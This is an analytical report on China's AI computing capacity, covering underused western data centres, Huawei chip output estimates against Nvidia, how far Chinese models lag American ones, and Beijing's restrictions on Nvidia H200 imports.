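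The share of racks that hold servers is also a different measure from how much those servers are used. Irene and Nick report that the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily described an AI computing centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city. Fewer than half of its racks held servers, and those servers were in use less than 30% of the time. Together, these rates mean the centre did less than 15% of the work it had room for. It cost over 30 million yuan a year to run. The Star reports that China's State Information Centre puts processor use on privately held servers below 5%, but that figure covers ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence about AI chips.

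Electricity use gives a rough check on how many racks are occupied. Zhongwei, in Ningxia, had 331,000 standard racks by June 2026, according to the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily (2026), in *中卫绿电直供数据中心，发出电几乎全部变成算力*. At 2.5 kW each, they could draw about 830 MW. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) puts the yearly demand of the city's existing and planned data centres at 2.29 TWh, an average of 260 MW. A power company manager quoted in People's Daily implies a demand closer to 4.3 TWh, or 490 MW. If cooling adds a fifth to the racks' own consumption, the racks would be drawing between a quarter and a half of their rated power. The share of racks occupied may be higher, because servers rarely draw their full rated power.

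### Why customers stayed in the east

Long-distance data lines are expensive. Hanso reports that a private line carrying one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month and can make up 75% of the cost of some computing tasks. Data from Qingyang travels west to Lanzhou and then back through Xi'an before it reaches the east.

Cheap power can pay for such a line only if the customer uses a lot of electricity. The Strategist gives solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 in parts of the east. At a saving of 0.24 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a customer would need to use about 670,000 kilowatt-hours a month to cover the line, a constant load of roughly 900 kW. It would take about 360 standard racks to use that much power, more than a typical small business would rent, but only nine cabinets of current AI chips. If these prices are a fair guide, the programme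 was a poor deal for its early customers but is a much better one for AI companies.

The Beijing association also found that data centres with different operating systems and chips could not always run the jobs that eastern customers sent, and it blamed a lack of national technical guidance. Many western sites ended up storing data, so analysts called the programme "Eastern Data, Western Storage". Skilled staff were scarce too. Irene and Nick cite a 2021 industry survey in which northern, eastern and southern China had 87.5% of data-centre workers.

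Some subsidies discouraged companies from moving their computing west. In 2023 local governments introduced compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's computing bill. Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offered more generous vouchers than poorer western cities such as Kunming, according to The Strategist. In Zhengzhou, in central China, operators reportedly gave vouchers away to attract users (TechRadar, *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, citing MIT Technology Review).

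### Every province wants the same industry

Provinces outside the programme also built data centres. Shaanxi wasn't chosen as a hub, but it built 22 large data centres and three big-data parks with subsidies, hoping to become one later. Across China, developers announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, TechSpot reports. Some owners soon tried to sell their AI chips but found few buyers. Developers cancelled more than 100 projects because they were not financially viable.

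The Strategist treats Guizhou as the clearest failure, since the province has not made a profit on its data centres despite heavy subsidies. It also points to Guizhou's debts, corruption in its data industry and its rank of 22nd in regional GDP. The lack of profit is decent evidence of waste, but the GDP ranking isn't, because a few data centres could hardly change the size of a provincial economy. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) found that residents had gained jobs and better infrastructure, although researchers thought the economic benefits were limited. If Guizhou is losing money because it sells computing below cost, its taxpayers are subsidising the AI companies that use it.

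In July 2025 President Xi Jinping publicly criticised this pattern, complaining that officials' new projects were always in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The remark appeared on the front page of People's Daily, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). In the official text of the speech, published in the party journal Qiushi (2026), Xi tells cities to build on their own resources and "avoid homogeneous competition". The problem extended beyond computing. Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025) reports that electric-vehicle makers were using less than half their capacity, and that 26 provinces' energy storage targets totalled more than twice the national target.

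Xi's rebuke did not end the rush. A year later, *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described a "nationwide scramble" for data centres in which towns and counties were beating some major cities. Local officials may have concluded that AI was the safer choice despite what Xi had said.

### Vacant halls and a shortage of AI capacity

In the main reply to the critics, Everlyn and colleagues found in September 2026 that China had both high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity, and that developers were building and filling AI data centres remarkably fast.

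Both can be true because an old hall can't take new chips without being refitted. For example, a hall with 1,000 standard racks and 2.5 MW of power could supply only 25 cabinets drawing 100 kW each, leaving 975 places empty, and its air cooling would fail long before it reached 25. The owner would have to install liquid cooling and probably a bigger grid connection, and might do better to build a new hall next door. Empty racks still count in the vacancy rate, so even a successfully converted hall would look almost empty by that measure.

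Old data halls explain only part of the vacancy, however. The half-empty centre that Science and Technology Daily describes was built for AI, as were many of the projects TechSpot describes. Their owners had the wrong chips, poor locations or no customers. As late as March 2026, a newspaper under MIIT reported that some western hubs consisted mainly of general-purpose computers.

Demand has strengthened since 2025. China Money Network's *China's Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026) reports that the AI developers DeepSeek and Z.AI plan giant data centres at Ulanqab. In Zhongwei, companies had signed contracts for eight very large AI centres worth 188.5 billion yuan by June 2026, nearly as much as the whole programme had attracted two years earlier. Ma Zhenjun, a city data official, told People's Daily that three years ago the city had to visit companies one by one, but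 eastern firms now come to it. An official in charge of attracting investment has reason to say so, but the contracts support his account.

Finished capacity in Zhongwei has also grown quickly. Xinhua reports 283 EFLOPS for the city in August 2026, compared with 31 for all of Ningxia at the end of 2024. If both figures use 16-bit precision, that is a ninefold rise in under two years, though the 2027 goal of 800 is still far off. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, 283 EFLOPS would need about 600 MW at full load, more than either estimate of the cluster's actual electricity demand. Either Zhongwei's chips are more efficient than Horinger's, many of them are idle, or the official total is too high.

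### Beijing's corrections

The central government has tried to stop the worst projects. It restricts new sites in cities where existing ones are half-empty, and now also requires large projects to get national approval before construction. BTW Media also reports a ban on small local-government projects. These rules should prevent some waste, but a limit based on average rack use could block a good AI site because old data halls nearby are empty.

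Zhongwei made a more promising change. It now rewards builders only once they have found clients and installed the equipment. This removes the incentive to put up empty buildings and doesn't require anyone in Beijing to forecast demand.

Planners also want to sell surplus computing power. In May 2025, MIIT published a plan to link computing centres across the country, with common standards due by 2026 (Gong, 2025, *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*). Two months later, Reuters reported that the NDRC was assessing the whole sector and that Beijing wanted a state-run cloud service for spare computing (Malay Mail, 2025). MIIT was working with the three state telecom carriers on the connections. The platform is due in 2028, and the National Data Administration expects to finish the main national data infrastructure in 2029.

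Such a network could find users for idle servers, though mainly for work that can wait. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* names slow connections and mismatched hardware as the main obstacles. The Beijing association found the same faults in the original programme.

The plans for 2026 to 2030 call for more of the programme, so they don't support Irene and Nick's description of Beijing as backtracking on the move west. The programme's purpose has changed, however. Ma notes that the new energy plan now treats computing power as a source of electricity demand rather than as buildings to construct efficiently.

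### Electricity straight from wind and solar farms

The energy plan's new tool is "green direct connection", in which a wind or solar farm supplies a customer through its own line instead of selling to the grid. The first large project for data centres opened in Zhongwei in May 2026. Four lines run from a 500 MW solar farm in the desert to the data-centre cluster about a kilometre away. A 1.5 GW wind farm 40 kilometres to the south was due to join it in September, so that wind could replace solar power at night. The whole project cost 8.7 billion yuan.

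The direct lines lose less than 3% of the electricity, compared with about 5% through the grid. This small saving matters less to customers than the price. A manager at Zhonglian Data, which is building a large site in Zhongwei, told People's Daily that power there costs almost half as much as in the east, and called the price decisive for the investment. China Mobile's data centre in the cluster already gets more than 80% of its electricity from renewable sources.

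The project should generate 4.3 TWh a year, nearly twice the demand that Xinhua reports for the cluster. The cluster will still depend on the grid, because output will exceed demand on windy afternoons and fall short on calm nights. A Xinhua photo report shows a new 330-kilovolt substation under construction nearby to serve the growing load. *China Bets on Renewable Energy to Gain an AI Edge* (Liu, 2026) describes the approach as a way to offer data centres cheaper and more reliable power. The power will probably be cheaper, but its reliability will still come largely from the grid or from batteries.

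Grid companies have reason to dislike direct supply because they sell less power to some of their best customers but must still keep lines and power stations ready for them. If data centres pay little for this backup, other customers or the state will bear the cost, and part of the low price in Zhongwei will be a hidden subsidy.

### Waste, or capacity built early?

An empty data hall with land, fibre and a grid connection can keep much of its value for years, even if it needs new cooling. But chips lose value quickly, so an AI centre that runs its servers only 30% of the time for three years has wasted most of what it spent on them.

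By a rough calculation, building halls early breaks even if about 63% of them eventually fill. Epoch AI assumes $12 billion per gigawatt for the building, land and utility works, and leaving that idle for three years at 5% interest costs about $1.9 billion. A hall that never fills therefore loses $13.9 billion. The calculation assumes that a ready hall lets an AI company open one year sooner, which would bring in at least $10 billion of revenue by Pandey and colleagues' estimate. If only half of that revenue is profit, the break-even share rises to 82%. Chinese buildings are probably cheaper, which would lower both percentages.

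However, spare data-centre halls save no time while chips are the binding constraint. China's empty halls could become valuable if chip supply improves suddenly, and in that sense the programme's value depends partly on whether Huawei can produce more chips.

Average utilisation can't show whether the early vacancy was wasteful, because each wave of new buildings pulls the average down. A better test would track the halls finished in each year and record how full they were one, two and four years later. For each hall, the record would include the share of racks rented, the electricity drawn as a share of the connection's capacity, and the share of time the chips spend on paid work. The early vacancy was justified if most halls from 2022 and 2023 are now full of paying customers, but mostly wasteful if the new customers have all gone into newer buildings nearby. Grid companies could already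 provide much of this evidence from their meter readings.

Even if the data halls filled, the programme may not have been the cause. Planners chose hubs with cheap power and, in Guizhou's case, an existing industry, so AI companies might have gone to some of them anyway. Shaanxi is a useful comparison because it had cheap electricity and eager officials but no hub status. If its data centres have filled as fast as those in Ningxia and Gansu, Beijing's choice of hubs made little difference.

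## Chip supply estimates and the gap between Chinese and American models

The Chinese state has tried harder to secure chips than any other input. Huawei leads the effort. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes processors for Huawei, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is starting to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, report that the latest national chip fund, Big Fund III, invested $2 billion in CXMT. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after buying almost none. CXMT has since attracted private money too. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, reports that CXMT's shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading and that ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with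 the company.

American export controls work against all of this. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the aim is to stop China from developing and running AI at scale. The controls also stop Chinese AI chip designers from using foreign factories, such as those of Taiwan's TSMC, and restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines. In December 2024 Washington added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the list but gave a month's notice. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month, out of the 13 million that China obtained in total.

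### Counting Huawei's chips by their memory

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 chip output from its memory supply, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer in China than processors are. For each source of memory, Epoch identifies which Ascend chip can use it and estimates how many of those chips it could supply. Epoch then converts these estimates into H100-equivalents. An Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as an H100, and the older 910C about three-quarters as many.

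| Source of memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

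Epoch AI's published median is slightly higher, at 880,000 H100 equivalents. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, which comes from 5.9 million chips worth nearly four H100s each on average. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6% of Nvidia's total.

The largest row is based on a press report of Huawei's plans, which Epoch AI checked against CXMT's production. The estimates of smuggled memory are the most speculative, but removing them would lower the total by less than a fifth. A bigger uncertainty is how quickly CXMT's memory turns into finished chips. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's forecast production rate only in December, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of an Ascend. Together, they cut the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. Without them, the estimate of Huawei's output would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, still only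 5% of Nvidia's.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic, predicting that Huawei could not make even 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to supply enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. But Huawei's stockpile lasted longer than they expected, and Huawei designed a chip that doesn't need HBM. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Forecasts based on Huawei continuing to make the same kind of chip are likely to be too low.

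### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026, so its longer projections assume that Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

| Year | Huawei, Chinese HBM only (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 0.12 million | 23 million | Nearly 200 to 1 |
| 2028 | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 100 to 1 |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | Nearly 100 million, if output stops growing in 2028 | About 7 to 1 |

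The gap is mainly due to memory supply in 2026, but by 2028 chip performance matters almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. Together these give Nvidia a lead of nearly 200 to 1. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 to 1 as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 to 1. More memory would help Huawei less in 2028 than today because its processors would use it less efficiently.

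The 2030 row is a rough scenario. It assumes that China makes 2 million memory wafers a month and devotes 30% of them to HBM, which would be about 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes values for the speed and memory of a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published.

Even smuggling on an implausible scale would not close the gap. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. The gap is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, which often limits inference. By that measure, Huawei would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's 2028 output instead of 1%. Nvidia's plans are also uncertain, since it may put less memory in its next flagship chip.

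All these figures are for Huawei alone. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028 and that rivals such as Cambricon get the rest. If those rivals used their share as well as Huawei did, China's total would be about 50% larger than Huawei's.

### The more optimistic case

In a deliberately generous scenario, McGuire assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's computing output still falls from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips improve so quickly.

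Huawei's own roadmap is more ambitious about chip quality. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to launch two versions of the Ascend 960 in the first and third quarters of 2027. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that the training version is due three quarters earlier than planned, but that Huawei admits it can't make enough chips. Epoch AI expects that in late 2028 the next generation, the Ascend 970, will be nearly as fast as a chip Nvidia released in late 2024.

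Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips, with up to 8,192 in its new system compared with 72 in a current Nvidia rack. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's most competitive area. However, data moves more slowly between distant parts of such a large system, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much more slowly. Huawei also wants to sell chips abroad, which would leave fewer for Chinese developers. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) names Malaysia and Egypt as possible markets.

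The best evidence for optimism comes from what Chinese companies have done with the chips they have. Meituan, a delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates the work with a standard rule, which multiplies the parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens and then by six:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 calculations

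This is about a tenth of what a leading model takes, and LongCat performs below the best models. Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days. Kimi K3, a much stronger model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, probably took a little more than twice as much computation as LongCat. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model of that size in about 49 days, and that the same number of Nvidia GB300s could do it in about five.

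A full development programme, including experiments, would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950DTs for much of a year. If Epoch AI is right that Huawei will make 320,000 of them in 2026, that is enough for three to six such programmes, with none left to serve users. China can probably train strong models on its own chips, but it can't supply enough of them to every developer.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's in inference than in training. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that 16,000 Huawei chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for inference, but estimates that one Nvidia chip is worth eight to ten of Huawei's in training. Cunningham also estimates that a 950DT uses about as much electricity per token as a GB300. If so, cheap Chinese power would be a small advantage in inference, which it wasn't with the less efficient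 chips at Horinger.

Chinese state media sometimes make larger claims from chip counts alone. Li describes the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou as China's first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI chips, and reports that it could meet 5 to 10% of the country's demand for tokens. The cluster would equal about 50,000 H100s if its chips were as fast as the Ascend 950, but many Chinese chips are slower.

### Why money builds power plants faster than chips

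China makes its own solar panels and transformers, so more spending on power soon produces more electricity, but its chip factories depend on foreign machines. The most important are lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the advanced ones. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and riskier. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese companies to produce their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

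Yield, the share of chips that work, is also hard to buy. In July 2025 Epoch AI put SMIC's reported yields on comparable chips below 50%, against 90% at TSMC. Large chips suffer most because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random,

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. A phone processor of 137 square millimetres with a 70% yield implies a D of about 0.0026. At the same defect rate, an AI processor of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12%. This is probably why the processor dies in the Ascend 950 are smaller than those in the 910C. A subsidy can pay for the wasted silicon, but engineers have to find the causes of the defects, and they learn mostly by making more chips.

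The software for Huawei's Ascend chips also takes time to develop. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

State direction has still achieved a lot where companies could buy the equipment. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, when 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. This was easier because Japan and the Netherlands often matched American export controls six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies used the time to stockpile machines. The chip shortage is therefore better evidence that planners can't quickly replace suppliers that refuse to sell than that they are bad at building chip factories.

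### Have the controls helped Huawei?

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, and Huang said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50%. Developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to make Huawei's work, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its software and later chips. Cunningham thinks the controls may increasingly affect how Chinese companies design their models more than whether they can build them.

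The controls have probably strengthened the national effort, but so far they have reduced its output. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. That is about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, over four times as many as Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make. Chinese developers also still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, so Huawei's software improves more slowly than the argument implies.

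The effort could produce results around 2030 or 2031. By then Huawei plans to stack processor layers, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit in more transistors without better lithography. It reports that a 2026 phone chip made this way has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. The first Ascend chip to use the technique should follow in 2030, and Huawei's target for 2031 is to match the transistor density of a far more advanced process than SMIC's current one.

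Chinese companies have decades of experience in assembling chips, and they can still import most of the machines that bond layers together. But a stacked chip needs both layers to work. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of two-layer phone chips would be good, compared with roughly 1% of two-layer large AI chips, even before any bonding failures. Nvidia also expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, made with a much denser process, so Huawei could still be behind in 2031 even if its chips are far better than they are now.

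### Imports, smuggling and rented computing

Most of the computing power available to Chinese companies still comes from foreign chips. ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million H100-equivalents breaks down as follows:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
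| Chips rented or leased abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Chinese designers supplied about a third of China's AI computing, and many of the Huawei chips in that third contain processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. After decades of industrial policy and four years of export controls, China has therefore obtained less of its AI computing through state mobilisation than from foreign suppliers.

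Nearly half of the legal imports are H20s, slower chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of the much faster H200. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. They would also roughly double ChinaTalk's total. But Beijing has limited purchases, and ChinaTalk counted no H200s because it could not confirm any orders.

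The smuggling total consists of 140,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure is only a rough guide, because ChinaTalk raised it by 30%, from 240,000, in response to news of one alleged scheme.

Renting is the largest source and, unlike smuggling, is legal, because the controls cover the sale of chips and not their use over the internet. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. This seems wrong for a run entirely inside one foreign data centre. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

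Rented computing could also grow faster than Huawei's production. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese companies to lease almost 4 GW abroad by 2029. If those sites use Nvidia chips as efficient as Abilene's, they could hold up to 5 million H100-equivalents, several times what Huawei might make in 2028 with Chinese memory. The US government could block this leasing by changing a rule. For the next few years, American policy on renting may matter more to Chinese developers than Beijing's support for Huawei.

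### How far Chinese models trail

The best Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these chip totals suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It compares each one with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as well on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

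The measured gap depends on the date used. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot had offered the model through its own service since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and the gap on that date was 52 days. SemiAnalysis finds that the gap has moved in cycles, with open models catching up to one generation just before the next one appears.

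Most other tests show a longer lag. In October Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*) found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the frontier. In April the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across a range of skills. On Epoch AI's broader index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

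Public benchmarks probably overstate Chinese models' capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, July 2026) based its headline on Kimi K3's high scores in coding and text comparisons. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found K3 well behind the leading American models. Three months is therefore probably the low end of the current gap. There is some evidence that the gap is shrinking, however, since UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured it at four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

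### Why the model gap is smaller than the compute gap

Part of the explanation is how fast training runs have grown. McGuire reports that the computing used in the largest ones has increased about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips reaches the leader's present level of computing in about 19 months, even if it learns nothing from the leader.

Followers learn a great deal, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways for a company with little computing power to keep up:

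- **Inventing better methods.** This probably favours the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay researchers more.
- **Copying published or leaked ideas.** This saves research costs, but leaders can copy too, especially from open models.
- **Distillation, or training on the answers of a stronger model.** This helps followers most and may cut the computing they need several-fold.

If distillation cut the computing needed to a quarter, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, a lag of about eight months at the same growth rate. The factor of four is illustrative, but the result is close to the seven-month average. General progress in training methods shortens the lag further.

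Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distilling its Claude models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar accusation against Moonshot. Distilled models can do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, which would fit the larger gaps on private tests and cybersecurity. Tuning models to public benchmarks would produce the same pattern without distillation.

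Efficient model designs also let developers do more with scarce chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, so it needs far less computation than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. American developers can use such designs too, which limits how much the designs narrow the gap.

The chip shortage is easier to see when companies have to serve users. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights partly solved that problem by letting other companies run the model on their own chips.

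The gap between Chinese and American models can therefore be small even if China has a severe chip shortage. A small gap is also weak evidence for state direction, since Moonshot is a private company and neither distillation nor efficient design requires a government plan. Epoch AI thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and might widen as American companies opened much larger data centres.

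### Models that American companies have not released

All these comparisons use models that the public or outside testers can try. Raschka notes that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap between the best models inside each country's companies is roughly:

private gap = public gap + American release delay − Chinese release delay

Suppose the public gap is three months, the American company holds its model back for four months, and the Chinese company holds its model back for one. The private gap is then six months. If both companies wait equally long, the public gap equals the private gap. Outsiders rarely know either delay, and both can change from one model to the next.

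Longer delays in releasing American models would also make distillation harder, because Chinese developers can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. The gap between released models might not widen at first, since both American and Chinese ones would improve more slowly. Meanwhile, American companies could use their private models to speed up their research. Epoch AI expects this effect to grow over the next few years and thinks it could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

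## The record of political approval: chip purchases, model licensing and investment

The Chinese government has kept Chinese companies from buying chips that they wanted and that the US government was willing to let them buy. This limits AI scaling much more directly than American companies' occasional decisions to hold back finished models. The Chinese government also reviews chatbots before their public release, punished its largest technology companies between 2020 and 2022, and influences who may invest in or acquire AI companies. These powers differ greatly in how much they affect China's supply of computing.

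### What Beijing told companies about Nvidia chips

For most of 2025 the dispute was about Nvidia's weaker chips, such as the H20. Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again in July. Within weeks the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. In September the CAC reportedly told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Later that autumn Beijing told state-funded data centres to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them.

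In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, according to McGuire. But each purchase also needed permission from the NDRC, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* explains. In May 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said that Chinese sales of the H200 had brought in no revenue so far and that the company didn't know whether China would let any of the chips in, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

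In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia chips if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be under 200,000, which Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, puts at less than half of what the companies had requested. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 per company, but Chinese regulators wanted most of the chips kept off the mainland and pointed buyers to Hong Kong. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

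Most of these details come from reporters' unnamed sources, but Nvidia's accounts are consistent with them. The company had earned nothing from licensed chip sales to China by May, then sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Known deliveries to the mainland were about 10,000 per company, so some of the chips Nvidia sold may be among those in Hong Kong.

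Hong Kong is an odd place to send the chips, because it doesn't have enough electricity to run them all. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need about 750 MW before cooling. The mainland could supply that from well under 1% of its estimated 140 GW of usable spare capacity. The government has kept these chips away from the cheap, plentiful power that is supposed to be China's advantage.

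### How much computing China gave up

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it does as many calculations per second as an H100, though its memory is faster. There are three ways to estimate how many chips Beijing kept out. One uses American licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

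| Method | Chips forgone | Share of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents already in China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies' requests above Beijing's reported July limit | At least 200,000 | 11% |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 33% |
| American approvals minus about 80,000 sold | 800,000 | 44% |

The middle estimate is the best because those chips exist and companies want them. The highest estimate includes AMD chips and assumes that customers would have bought everything Washington approved. Even so, 600,000 H100-equivalents is about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

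The loss matters most for training. Cunningham estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took 2.4 × 10^25 calculations. At 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, 50,000 H200s could finish a run of that size in about 19 days, and the Hong Kong stockpile would be enough for 12 such clusters. A company with only 10,000 H200s would need about three months. Cunningham also says the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing in a whole development programme. If so, the whole programme would take over 15 months on those 10,000 chips, though ByteDance and Tencent also have other chips.

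China's net loss is probably smaller than 600,000 chips. Companies that can't import H200s can rent Nvidia chips abroad, and small quantities of H200s have reached the mainland through intermediaries. The rule for state-funded data centres may also have reduced China's chip supply less than it seems to, because it partly moves chips between owners. When chips are scarce, private companies will gladly take the ones a state data centre has to give up.

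### The case for blocking imports

Beijing's main reason is that large imports of American chips would hurt its plan to build a domestic chip industry. It has also cited cybersecurity. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing made the July decision to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as the goal.

McGuire explained the refusal of the H20 differently, calling it almost certainly a tactic to make Washington offer something better. That was a reasonable guess in December 2025, but it fits later events less well, because Washington did offer something better and Beijing still kept most of it out for the next 11 months. Chinese officials could have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but concern for the domestic industry is the simpler explanation.

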